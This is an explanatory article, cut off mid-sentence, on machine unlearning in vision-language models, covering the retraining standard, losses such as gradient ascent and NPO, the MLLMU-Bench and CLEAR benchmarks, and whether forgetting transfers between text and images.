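# Machine unlearning for multimodal language models and how it is evaluated

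## What does it mean for a vision-language model to forget something?

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the idea in 2015. Researchers have since applied it to image classifiers, to text-only language models and, mostly since 2024, to vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. A vision-language model can output the same fact in response to a photograph or a name, which makes forgetting harder to define.

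Lena Forsberg is one of 500 fictional people created for a benchmark in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024). Her face came from an image generator, and GPT-4o wrote her biography, in which she is an environmental scientist who was born in Stockholm, lives in Oslo and has a cat called Saffron. Once a model has trained on her profile, a user can ask it an image question, by showing her photograph and asking who she is or where she lives, or a text question, such as what Lena Forsberg does for a living, with no photograph. A model that no longer names her from the photograph may still give her job to anyone who types her name, and researchers disagree about whether forgetting her should also prevent that.

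Even before unlearning, vision-language models recall facts less reliably from a picture of something than from its name. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, asked seven models the same questions twice, once naming the thing and once only showing it. They kept a question only if the model could identify the thing in the picture and could answer correctly when given both picture and name. Even so, the models answered 84.7% correctly from the name and 42.05% from the picture. The test items were landmarks, dishes, everyday objects and handwritten digits, so the gap for faces may differ. Still, a wrong answer to an image question is weak evidence that a model has forgotten a fact, because models often fail such questions when they still know the fact.

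### Where the knowledge sits

A typical vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors. A projector converts those vectors into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted image and the question as input and produces the answer piece by piece. In LLaVA, the model family that most of this research uses, the developers kept the vision encoder fixed and trained the projector and the language model to work with it. The language model had learned many facts from text before it was trained on any images.

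So "Lena lives in Oslo" is spread across the parts of the model that register the face, link it to a person, and supply the city. According to *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues, 2026), targeted removal is hard mainly because the same internal representations serve many purposes, so breaking one association can disturb unrelated behavior.

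In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the invented profiles, then looked for the components through which names and faces affect its answers. They swapped the photograph or the name for another person's so that the model no longer answered correctly, then restored the original internal signals one component at a time and checked whether the correct answer returned. Names took effect in layers 0 to 5 of the language model, and faces around layers 7 to 12, after the model had combined information from across the image. In both cases, the feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which process each input position separately, mattered most.

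A component can carry a fact without storing it, so Ko and colleagues ran a second test. They copied weights from the model that had learned the profiles into one that had not. The MLP weights alone restored about 80% of what the MLP and attention weights restored together, and the attention weights alone restored 58%. These shares sum to more than 100%, which suggests some duplication. They also compared the weights that matter for questions about identity with those that matter for visual questions, such as the color of a person's hair. The overlap was greatest in the vision encoder and the projector, so edits there are more likely to damage ordinary vision.

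That suggests the language model is the part to change, although *AIM* (2026) describes a method that changes only the vision encoder. However, Ko and colleagues traced facts they had added shortly before, and facts from a model's original training may be more widely spread.

### The retraining standard

The usual motive for unlearning is legal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to request the deletion of their personal data, but deleting a database record doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Retraining the model without the record would remove its influence, but few developers could afford to do that for every request.

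Success is still defined by comparison with retraining. The full training data *D* is divided into a forget set *F*, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set *R*, which is everything else. The retrained reference model is trained on *R* alone. Because training involves chance, the same data can yield many slightly different models, so the definition has to compare distributions of models. Exact unlearning produces models with the same probability distribution as retraining on *R*. Approximate unlearning allows a gap up to a stated tolerance.

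One common way to measure that gap comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about any one person's data. Write Θ′ for the unlearned model and Θ_R for the retrained one. Then for every set of possible outcomes *S*,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome could be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Some methods come with a proof of this kind, but they need second derivatives of the training loss, which are out of reach for large language models, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, note.

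In practice, researchers put the same questions to both models and compare the answers. Using invented people makes this practical, because researchers can take a model that hasn't been trained on any of the profiles and train it on only the retained ones. *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024), the other main benchmark of that year, calls the result the "gold" model. The gold model will still answer questions about Lena Forsberg, and if asked where she was born, it might well guess Stockholm from her surname. An unlearned model that never says Stockholm therefore matches the gold model less closely than one that sometimes does.

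How much of the research meets this standard is another matter. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should refer only to work that aims to match retraining on a precisely specified forget set. They find the word in use for at least five other things:

- lowering the probability of particular outputs
- scrambling the model's internal representations so that its answers become unreliable
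- editing a fact into a different one
- training the model to refuse or to say "I don't know"
- filtering inputs and outputs while leaving the model's weights alone

They do not object to any of these aims, but they criticize papers for claiming deletion and then testing only whether the model fails to give the reference answer. A model that refuses every question passes such a test perfectly, even though it behaves very differently from a model retrained without the data.

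The test can also miss general skills the model learned from the data. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must later remove them. If the model declines the original problems but still solves new ones better than it would have without that training, it still has skills it gained from the traces.

Yoon and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that nobody can retrain a frontier model to obtain the reference. They answer that a paper can use a stated substitute or make a more modest claim, and that the difficulty of retraining is no reason to redefine the goal. Another objection is that users only care whether the information comes out. Yoon and colleagues grant that stopping the output is often enough, but rewording the question or training the model a little further can bring back answers it has only stopped giving.

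The strongest objection to the retraining standard is that the retrained model may be the wrong target. If Lena's address also appears on a page in the retain set, the retrained model will still give it out. Yoon and colleagues reply that the model would then be using data it is allowed to use, and that requiring it to withhold the address anyway is a policy choice. That is consistent, but it would be little comfort to someone who had asked for erasure. The standard measures what particular data contributed to a model, not whether anyone can still get the address. It does at least provide a fixed point of comparison, which a score for wrong answers lacks.

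### Training a model to forget

Most of the methods in the benchmarks train the model further with an altered loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still uses these general-purpose losses as its main baselines. Each training item consists of an image, a question and an answer, and text-only questions just omit the image, so the same formulas work for questions with and without images.

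Write *p*(*a*|*x*) for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer *a* when the input is *x*. Ordinary training minimizes the average of −log *p*. Call that average *L*_F on the forget set and *L*_R on the retain set. Gradient ascent simply reverses the sign on the forget set:

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = -L_F = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log p(a|x)\big].$$

This method reverses the original training by lowering log *p*, the log-probability of the answer. Because log *p* has no lower limit, training can keep lowering the answer's probability long after the model has stopped giving that answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a text-only model that had learned about invented authors. The model's general performance soon fell to zero and its output became gibberish. Its resemblance to the retrained model improved briefly, then declined.

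Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set as a counterweight:

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = -L_F + L_R.$$

This helps less than one might expect. For example, a model might start out answering one forget item and one retain item correctly with probability 0.8 each. With equal weights and natural logarithms, the objective is the logarithm of the ratio of the forget item's probability to the retain item's, so it starts at 0. The table compares two possible results of unlearning, and its last column is for the method discussed next.

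| | Forget item | Retain item | Gradient difference | NPO plus retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Mild outcome | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.95 | 0.59 |
| Damaged model | 0.001 | 0.1 | −4.61 | 2.31 |

Lower is better, so gradient difference ranks the damaged model first. Its forget probability is 100 times lower than in the mild outcome and its retain probability is 7 times lower, and the first drop reduces the loss more than the second increases it. A model with a forget probability of 0.001 and a retain probability of 0.7 would score better still, so the loss doesn't reward damage itself, but it sets no limit on how much damage further forgetting can offset.

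Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy, does set a limit. It compares the current model with a fixed reference model, whose probabilities are *p*_ref:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p(a|x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The reference is normally the model before unlearning, and β controls how sharply the pressure to forget declines. The loss cannot fall below zero. In the example, with β = 1, cutting the forget probability from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the loss by only about 0.23, while the harm to the retain item raises it by 1.95. The mild outcome therefore has a lower loss than the damaged model, whose loss is higher even than that of the model that has forgotten nothing.

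The gradient shows the same thing. NPO's is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

In the example, this weight falls from 1 at the start to 0.22 when the forget probability reaches 0.1, and to 0.0025 when it reaches 0.001. As β goes to zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. When they had the text-only model forget 10% of the invented authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that brought the model statistically close to the retrained one while largely keeping its other abilities.

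The two multimodal benchmarks do not seem to use NPO in this form. In their main text, Liu and colleagues describe the reference model as fine-tuned only on the retain set. In their appendix, they first describe it as trained on the entire dataset and then, a few sentences later, as fine-tuned only on the retain set. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which takes its NPO settings partly from MLLMU-Bench, describes it as trained on the entire dataset. Ko and colleagues use the model before unlearning as the reference, as Zhang and colleagues do. Dontsov and colleagues take their notation from another method, in which the reference model is tuned to answer "I don't know".

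The choice of reference can reverse the ranking. If the reference is a retrained model that gives Lena's true city a probability of 0.05, the mild outcome in the table scores 2.55 and the damaged model scores 2.34. A retain-only reference also requires the developer to train the model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. NPO results from different papers may describe different procedures if the papers use different references.

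The remaining standard methods differ mainly in what they put in place of the old answer and how they protect the rest:

- KL minimization uses gradient ascent on the forget set and penalizes any change in the model's predictions on the retain set. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
- "I don't know" tuning trains the model to give that reply to forget-set questions, alongside ordinary training on the retain set.
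- LLMU combines gradient ascent, training on replacement answers and the same penalty on the retain set. The original version drew its replacement answers at random, and Dontsov and colleagues use "I don't know".
- DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to rank "I don't know" above the true answer to the same question, relative to a reference model.
- SCRUB treats the original model as a fixed teacher and trains a student copy to match it on the retain set and depart from it on the forget set.
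- RMU works inside the model, pushing its internal activations on forget-set inputs towards a fixed random direction while holding those on retain-set inputs near their original values.

Under Yoon and colleagues' classification, gradient ascent and NPO are suppression, "I don't know" tuning is refusal, and RMU is obfuscation. None of these losses contains the retrained reference model, except NPO with a retain-only reference. They push the model away from the old answers, or towards a stock reply or noise, and only a separate test can show whether it ends up close to the retrained model.

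## What do MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR test, and how did the methods score?

MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR both appeared in October 2024 and follow the same basic procedure. Researchers fine-tune a vision-language model on invented people until it can answer questions about them. They choose some of those people as the forget set, apply an unlearning method, and then question the model about the forget set, the invented people it should still know, and real celebrities. This became the usual design. According to *PULSE*, a later evaluation protocol, existing benchmarks mostly test whether a model can unlearn, in a single step, facts that experimenters have just added by fine-tuning.

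Invented people make the tests easier to interpret. A model may have seen a real person's photograph during its original training, and then nobody can say exactly what information it already had about that person. Dontsov and colleagues give this as one reason for using computer-generated faces. They also expect real faces to be harder to unlearn, so good scores on invented people wouldn't guarantee good scores on real ones.

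### How MLLMU-Bench works

MLLMU-Bench covers 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities, with seven image questions and seven text questions about each person. The forget set is 5%, 10% or 15% of the invented people (25, 50 or 75). Questions about the celebrities, who play no part in the unlearning, test whether it damages what the model knew before the experiment.

A model could learn to fail on the exact photographs and wordings used in unlearning but still recognize the person in a new picture. To test for this, Liu and colleagues made held-out examples for the forgotten people, using an image generator to show each face in a different pose and GPT-4o to reword the questions or write new ones.

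The questions come in three formats. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the percentage of correct answers. Liu and colleagues want an unlearned model to do no better than random guessing, but they don't say what guessing would score. Their printed examples have four options, so it would score 25%.

For generation questions, the model writes its own answer, which gets two scores. The first, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with the correct one, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. If the correct answer is "Lena Forsberg lives in Oslo, Norway" and the model writes "Lena Forsberg lives in Bergen, Norway", five of the six words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.83 even though the answer is wrong. The second score is less likely to miss such errors, because GPT-4o compares the answer with the profile and rates its factual accuracy from 1 to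 10. In the examples that guide the rating, an answer with the wrong Italian city as a birthplace gets 1, and one with the right kind of pet but the wrong name gets 5.

In the fill-in-the-blank questions, the model completes a sentence with a missing detail, and only an exact match counts as correct. These questions are meant to show what someone could extract from the model if they knew little more than a person's name.

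In all three formats, any wrong answer about a forgotten person counts as success. In one printed example, about a man with a pet turtle, the model filled in the blank with "dogggggg" after gradient ascent, and Liu and colleagues marked the answer as unlearned. A model retrained without the man's profile would presumably have named a real animal.

### Gradient ascent hurt everyone about equally

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 5% of the people in the forget set. "Untreated" means the model after it has learned the profiles and before any unlearning.

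| | Multiple choice, forget set | Multiple choice, retain set | Factuality, forget set | Factuality, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 51.70% | 46.11% | 6.78 | 6.41 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.40% | 39.09% | 3.38 | 2.97 |
| Gradient difference | 43.60% | 41.07% | 3.05 | 4.14 |
| KL minimization | 46.80% | 38.83% | 5.04 | 4.20 |
| NPO | 45.61% | 42.61% | 3.41 | 4.38 |
| Prompting | 46.80% | 42.99% | 4.51 | 5.42 |

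Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on the forget set, 7.0 points on the retain set and 6.2 points on celebrities. Factuality scores fell by 3.40 on the forget set and 3.44 on the retain set. The model got worse at answering questions about everyone, and there is little sign that it forgot the chosen 25 people in particular.

Gradient difference and NPO were more selective. Gradient difference lowered scores by 8.1 points on the forget set and 5.0 on the retain set, and NPO lowered them by 6.1 and 3.5. KL minimization lowered scores more on the retain set than on the forget set, even though its loss penalizes changes to the model's predictions about retained people.

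Some of these figures may be wrong. Liu and colleagues also tested a second model, Idefics2-8B, and at the 5% split its multiple-choice accuracies on the retain set and the held-out examples are identical to LLaVA's for the untreated model, gradient ascent and KL minimization. Six matches to two decimal places are unlikely to be a coincidence, so this looks like a copying error, and it affects the 7.0-point drop above. The conclusion about gradient ascent doesn't depend on that number, because the factuality scores are not duplicated and, at the 10% split, LLaVA's accuracy fell by 5.3 points on the forget set and 4.8 on the retain set. Idefics2 did somewhat better at that split, losing 16.7 points on the forget set and 9.4 on the retain set.

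It is also unclear how much LLaVA had learned to begin with. Even before unlearning, it chose the right option only about half the time and filled in about a quarter of the blanks correctly. After gradient ascent, its multiple-choice accuracy was still 19 points above the 25% presumed for guessing. The results don't include a retrained reference model, so the right target is unknown. A model that had never seen these people might well beat 25%, because a photograph gives clues to age and sex that can rule out some options.

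Results on the held-out examples are similarly mixed. At the 10% split, gradient ascent cut LLaVA's accuracy on these examples by 6.8 points, slightly more than on the original questions. The effect clearly extended beyond the photographs used in unlearning, but general damage to the model would produce the same result.

For the prompting baseline, Liu and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and told it not to generate any personal information. At the 5% split, this lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the forget set by the same amount as KL minimization and did less harm to the retain set. At the 10% split, accuracy barely fell, from 49.15% to 48.41% on the forget set and from 47.41% to 47.29% on the held-out examples. The instruction also doesn't distinguish between people the model should forget and those it should remember. In one example, the model refuses to name the hobby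 of a woman it was supposed to remember.

Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested general abilities. The methods that forgot most also tended to do worst on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, and on LLaVA-Bench, which measures how helpful a model's answers are. Some errors about retained people look like mixed-up facts. For example, one woman in the retained set studied at Cambridge and lives in Vancouver, but after gradient ascent the model said she had graduated from the University of British Columbia.

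The benchmark leaves out some cases that a real deletion request might involve. Liu and colleagues note that it has no group photographs in which a forgotten person appears beside a retained one. It also tests only whether a method can remove everything about a person, not a single fact such as an address.

### How CLEAR works

CLEAR builds on TOFU, a text-only benchmark that Pratyush Maini and colleagues released in 2024. TOFU has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, covering their birthplace, parents, books and so on. To give these authors faces, Dontsov and colleagues generated 2,000 portraits, estimated the age, sex and ethnicity of each, and picked a suitable one for each author by hand. Many of the authors are old, so the team also used an image editor to age some of the faces. A second image generator then placed each face in scenes based on the author's biography,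 and GPT-4o wrote the captions.

CLEAR combines 3,770 captioned images with TOFU's 4,000 text questions. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 fictional authors (1%, 5% or 10%). To check whether unlearning causes wider damage, Dontsov and colleagues added 150 celebrity faces and a set of general questions about images.

To reproduce a caption in CLEAR, a model has to connect a person's face with their name and describe what is in the picture. A typical caption describes Chukwu Akabueze, an invented Nigerian writer, smiling in a patterned shirt in front of a Lagos market. MLLMU-Bench also has image questions about things the picture doesn't show, such as the person's salary or father's job. A model could therefore do well on one benchmark's image tasks and badly on the other's.

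CLEAR uses ROUGE-L along with two scores based on the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. These can reveal knowledge that the model doesn't express in its own answers. Longer answers are automatically less probable, so both scores first adjust for length. If an answer *y* to the question *x* has |*y*| pieces, the adjusted probability is

$$q(y) = p(y|x)^{1/|y|}.$$

The probability score treats the question as multiple choice and divides the correct answer's *q* by the sum of *q* over all the options. If the correct answer has *q* = 0.6 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each, the score is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. A model with no preference among the four would score 0.25.

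The truth ratio compares wrong answers with a reworded version of the correct one, so that memorizing the exact wording doesn't help:

$$R = \frac{\text{average } q \text{ of five wrong answers}}{q \text{ of the reworded correct answer}}.$$

If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.2 and the reworded correct answer has a probability of 0.6, the ratio is about 0.33. It approaches 1 as the model stops assigning a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong ones.

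Dontsov and colleagues rescale the truth ratio to between 0 and 1 and take the harmonic mean of the three scores. This gives a "forget" score, which should be low, and a "retain" score, which should be high. The raw truth ratio rises as the model forgets, so it would need to be reversed before being included in the forget score, but they don't describe that step. The harmonic mean is also heavily weighted towards the lowest value. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have a harmonic mean of only 0.03. A model that writes gibberish could therefore get a forget score near zero because of ROUGE-L alone, even if its probabilities show that it retains the information.

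The last metric, Forget Quality, is the closest to the retraining standard because it compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those of the gold model, CLEAR's retrained reference model. TOFU makes this comparison with a statistical test and reports the p-value, which is high when the two sets of ratios are hard to tell apart. Dontsov and colleagues checked this method by training ten models on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the data. The p-value should have risen steadily as the models approached the one trained on everything, but it didn't. So they switched to the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and reported it so that the gold model scores 1.

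### CLEAR's scores are better but less consistent

Dontsov and colleagues ran the main experiment on a LLaVA model, with 20 authors in the forget set. These are the scores in their May 2025 preprint:

| | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Gold model | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| DPO | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| LLMU | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 |
| RMU | 0 | 0 |

Gradient ascent and RMU got forget scores of zero, well below the gold model's 0.19, by destroying what the model should have kept. DPO closed about four fifths of the gap between the untreated model and the gold model, with a small loss in performance on the retain set. LLMU closed a little over three fifths of the gap with no measured loss.

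That is a much better result than anything in MLLMU-Bench for LLaVA, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. Dontsov and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, so a method may have collapsed only because the settings didn't suit it. The numbers also vary between tables and versions of the paper. In a version that still reports Forget Quality as a p-value, the main table lists forget scores of 0.39 for both DPO and the untreated model and 0.37 for LLMU, which would mean that neither method forgot much.

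A Forget Quality of 0.9 is no evidence that a method has worked, because a model that has forgotten nothing can score about as high. The untreated model scores 0.85 out of 1. With a second model, Qwen2-VL-2B, the untreated version scores 0.97, even though its forget score is 0.40 and the gold model's is 0.05, so the two clearly differ in what they know. Gradient ascent lowers the forget score to 0.05 but gets a lower Forget Quality, 0.89. Dontsov and colleagues do not explain why the untreated model scores so high.

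Dontsov and colleagues also tested whether methods' rankings on one modality predict their rankings on both together. They report rank correlations of 0.7 for text-only results and 0.2 for image-only results. The first figure is doubtful, because the six forget scores in the same table give a correlation of about −0.27. The second comes from comparing LLaVA with a very different system, ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network that they trained to tell faces apart and that has no language model. A method's success on ResNet-18 may be a poor guide to its effect on LLaVA.

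The single-modality results show how much the choice of model matters. On the text-only model Llama-2-7B, "I don't know" tuning matched the gold model on both scores, with 0.24 on the forget set and 0.26 on the retain set. On Mistral-7B, the same method got a forget score of 0.45, barely better than the 0.47 from further training on the retain set. For faces, ResNet-18 still recognized 43% of the forget set after the best method that kept nearly all of the retained knowledge, compared with 15% for the gold model.

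### Unlearning with text, images or both

Both groups also tested which inputs to use during unlearning. If text alone were enough, a developer could skip the images and unlear​n more simply, with less computation.

Liu and colleagues compared text-only unlearning with joint unlearning on images and text, but did not test unlearning on images alone. With gradient ascent on LLaVA at the 5% split, joint unlearning lowered multiple-choice accuracy more on image questions, while text-only unlearning lowered it more on text questions. On generation and fill-in-the-blank questions, text-only unlearning lowered scores more, whether or not the question came with a photograph.

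Text-only unlearning's advantage on generation and fill-in-the-blank questions may come from damage to the model rather than from removing more knowledge. It did more damage to answers about retained people and celebrities, and Liu and colleagues found that it made the model collapse faster even after careful tuning. Generation and fill-in-the-blank questions require the model to follow instructions and write a sensible answer, so a damaged model will fail them even if the knowledge remains. Multiple-choice questions require less of this, and text-only unlearning had no general advantage on them. Liu and colleagues say they have not found the cause of the difference.

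CLEAR's evidence is mixed on whether joint unlearning outperforms unlearning with one modality, as Dontsov and colleagues write in the published abstract. LLMU supports the claim most clearly, with a reported forget score of 0.37 with text alone and 0.25 with both modalities. SCRUB performed about the same regardless of modality. DPO did worse with both, at least in the preprint's table comparing the modalities, where its forget score is 0.23 with images alone and 0.28 with both.

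That table also disagrees with the main results. DPO with both modalities scores 0.28 in one and 0.22 in the other, and the discussion of the comparison uses the main table's numbers. Gradient difference collapses in the main results but not in the comparison, although the unlearning should be the same in both. Dontsov and colleagues don't explain these differences. DPO's two scores for joint unlearning differ by more than the scores for images alone and for both modalities, so we can't tell from the table whether adding text helps or hurts.

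## Does forgetting through text or images alone remove the knowledge from both?

In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) argued that unlearning on text alone is enough to stop a vision-language model from producing harmful content. Images reach the language model in the same form as words, so they reasoned that a model that has learned from text not to produce such content should also avoid producing it when a request includes an image.

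They tested this on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, using harmful requests rather than facts about people. The training followed LLMU, with refusals as the replacement answers, and changed only the language model. On two sets of attacks that combine text and images, the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that a safety classifier flagged fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set and from 37.5% to 1.8% on the other. Unlearning with images took 14.7 hours, compared with 2.2 hours with text alone, and the classifier still flagged 28.5% and 21.0% of answers on the two sets.

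The comparison was uneven because the image dataset was small and covered fewer kinds of harm. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the weaker result to this limited coverage. When they used a more varied image dataset for ordinary refusal training, the rates fell to 7.9% and 6.8%, close to those for text-only unlearning.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that in existing safety benchmarks for multimodal language models, the written question often reveals what is risky about the image. A model can then refuse without using the image, which makes refusals learned from text appear to carry over to images.

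### Harmful requests and personal facts are different tests

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests as a broad category, and any refusal counts as a success. Unlearning facts about one person is more selective. The model should fail to answer "Where does this person live?" for Lena Forsberg but still answer it for the people in the retain set. Text-only unlearning ties this change to her name, which doesn't appear in a question that shows only her photograph. So there is less reason to expect forgetting to carry over from text to images, and two studies from 2026 suggest that the two kinds of unlearning behave differently.

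Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, applied the same kind of training as Chakraborty and colleagues to three models and tested whether unlearning carried over from text to images and from images to text. After text-only unlearning, a safety classifier flagged under 0.5% of the answers to harmful image prompts on every model. Unlearning with images carried over less well to 72 text-only requests on the same harmful subjects. The table gives the percentage of answers the classifier flagged and, after the slash, the percentage that contained no standard refusal phrase. The last column shows results for CrossInf, the method Balaji and colleagues propose.

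| | Before unlearning | After image unlearning | With CrossInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.1 / 73.6 | 13.9 / 40.3 | 1.4 / 43.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 15.3 / 95.2 | 2.8 / 3.1 | 0 / 5.9 |
| IDEFICS | 31.9 / 100 | 9.7 / 31.9 | 0 / 27.8 |

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model joins images and text. LLaVA's projector places the converted image beside the words of the question, so the language model can learn to process the two separately. InstructBLIP first compresses every image into 32 vectors, which they think ties images and text closely together. IDEFICS has extra layers throughout its language model that draw on the image. This connection is also close, but it is spread across the model, so ordinary unlearning may reach only part of it.

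This is plausible, but the models also differ in their vision encoders and training, and there is only one model of each design. In LLaVA, text-only unlearning carried over to images almost completely despite the loose connection.

In another test, Balaji and colleagues changed one part of each model at a time. Image unlearning affected responses to text requests only when it changed the language model. This result was inevitable for LLaVA because text-only requests don't pass through its vision encoder or projector.

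CrossInf looks for the parts of the language model that connect the two modalities. It needs a small probe set of examples from the modality that the developer isn't using for unlearning. For each block *b*, meaning one set of weights in one layer, it computes the score

$$S_b = \sum_{i,j}\left|\left(G_P\, C^{-1} G_F^{\top}\right)_{ij}\right|.$$

Each row of *G*_F summarizes the size of that block's gradients for one forget-set example, and *G*_P does the same for the probe set. The matrix *C* adjusts for how large and how correlated the forget-set gradients are. A high score means training on the forget set should strongly affect the model's behavior in the other modality. CrossInf then runs ordinary unlearning on the highest-scoring 50% of blocks in LLaVA, or 30% in the other two models, and freezes the rest. The probe set affects only the choice of blocks. The scoring adds 4–9% to training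 time.

On LLaVA, the classifier flagged one of 72 answers (1.4%) as harmful after CrossInf, instead of ten, but slightly more answers lacked a refusal phrase. Balaji and colleagues explain that LLaVA often produced broken text that neither refused nor helped. But when people rated a sample of answers, they found that the classifier had missed 74% of the harmful ones from models that had undergone unlearning, so the true rate after CrossInf is probably higher than 1.4%. Presenting the same content differently also brought back much of what text-only unlearning had suppressed, although CrossInf reduced this effect.

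### Facts transfer better from images to text

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, ran the corresponding test for facts. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, covers 250 real people, landmarks, films, companies and other things that the models could already identify from both a name and a picture, so it tests pre-trained knowledge. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact has a text question, such as where Taylor Swift was born, and an image question that shows her photograph instead of naming her. The benchmark uses one picture of each target for unlearning and another for testing.

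The experiments covered four methods: gradient ascent, NPO, a version of DPO that trains the model to prefer a false statement to the true one, and training on refusals such as "I don't know". On Qwen3-VL-8B, text-only NPO cut accuracy from 85.1% to 49.8% on text questions, but only from 82.6% to 71.0% on image questions. NPO with images cut accuracy to 45.2% on image questions and 62.9% on text questions. About a third of the effect carried over from text to images, and nearly three fifths from images to text. More of the effect also carried over from images to text than the reverse for all four methods and on the larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

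So text-only unlearning seems to be a poor way to remove facts from the image route, and the scores for retained targets make it look even worse. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Qwen3-VL-8B lost when all its weights could change.

| | Text-only unlearning, image questions: forget set | Same, retain set | Unlearning with images, text questions: forget set | Same, retain set |
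|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 8.4 | 17.0 | 18.3 | 17.3 |
| DPO | 6.8 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 8.5 |
| NPO | 11.6 | 11.9 | 22.2 | 12.5 |
| Refusal training | 10.0 | 9.1 | 20.8 | 9.9 |

After text-only unlearning, the model lost about as much accuracy on image questions about retained targets as on those about forgotten ones. The apparent partial transfer could therefore be mostly general damage. Some of it may also be spillover, because the retain set consists of things related to the targets. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, three of the four methods were selective, but only by 1 to 3 points. Transfer from images to text was clearly selective for every method except gradient ascent.

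Ko and colleagues found that names take effect in earlier layers than faces, which suggests one explanation. Text-only unlearning may mostly change how the model handles a name, in layers before faces have any influence. Unlearning with images may change later layers that text questions also pass through. Nobody has tested this on UNLINK-VL.

The model answered about half of the questions correctly even in the modality used for unlearning. It also did better on questions that needed two steps to reach a target's facts, such as questions about the country where a person was born. NPO with images cut accuracy by 45% in relative terms on image questions that asked for a fact directly, but by only 24% on image questions that needed two steps.

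### Both routes can fail on different facts

Average accuracy on each modality can also understate what a model still knows. Suppose a model knows ten facts about Lena. After unlearning, it fails the text questions for five of them and the image questions for the other five. It scores 50% on both, but a user who has her name and photograph can still get all ten.

*UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures modality alignment, or whether a model loses the same knowledge through both text and images. The benchmark has 653 profiles and extends the setup of MLLMU-Bench, according to *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026). Wang and colleagues tested existing unlearning methods and found that misalignment was common. This agrees with the mixed results of comparisons between text and images within MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR.

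Measuring agreement between a model's answers with and without an image is useful only alongside a forgetting score. A model that answers every question correctly both ways has perfect agreement but has forgotten nothing.

### Should the model still answer questions about the name?

Alignment between text and image forgetting matters only if the model is meant to lose the knowledge in both. *Single Image Unlearning* (Li, Wei et al., 2024) and *MMUNLEARNER* (Huo, Yan et al., 2025) instead aim for association removal, in which the model stops recognizing the target in pictures but still answers text questions about it. MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR aim for whole-concept removal, in which the model can do neither.

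The retraining standard can justify either goal, depending on what the forget set contains. Huo and colleagues want the model to behave as if it had never seen the target's images during visual training. A model retrained without pictures of a president would still know from text who the president was, so a method that also erased the text knowledge would have removed something it should have kept. But if the forget set contains every record of a person, including text, the retrained model should fail both image and text questions about them.

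Li and colleagues also give a practical reason for association removal. The facts are mostly in the language model, and other researchers have already studied how to remove them there.

The main argument for removing a whole concept comes from deletion law. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* that the European and Californian laws define personal information by its connection to an identifiable person, so it makes little difference whether someone gets it by typing a name or uploading a photograph. They would go further than most benchmarks and require that the model be unable to name a person from a record, match two pictures of the same person, or work out who someone is from their relatives.

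Which goal is right depends on the request:

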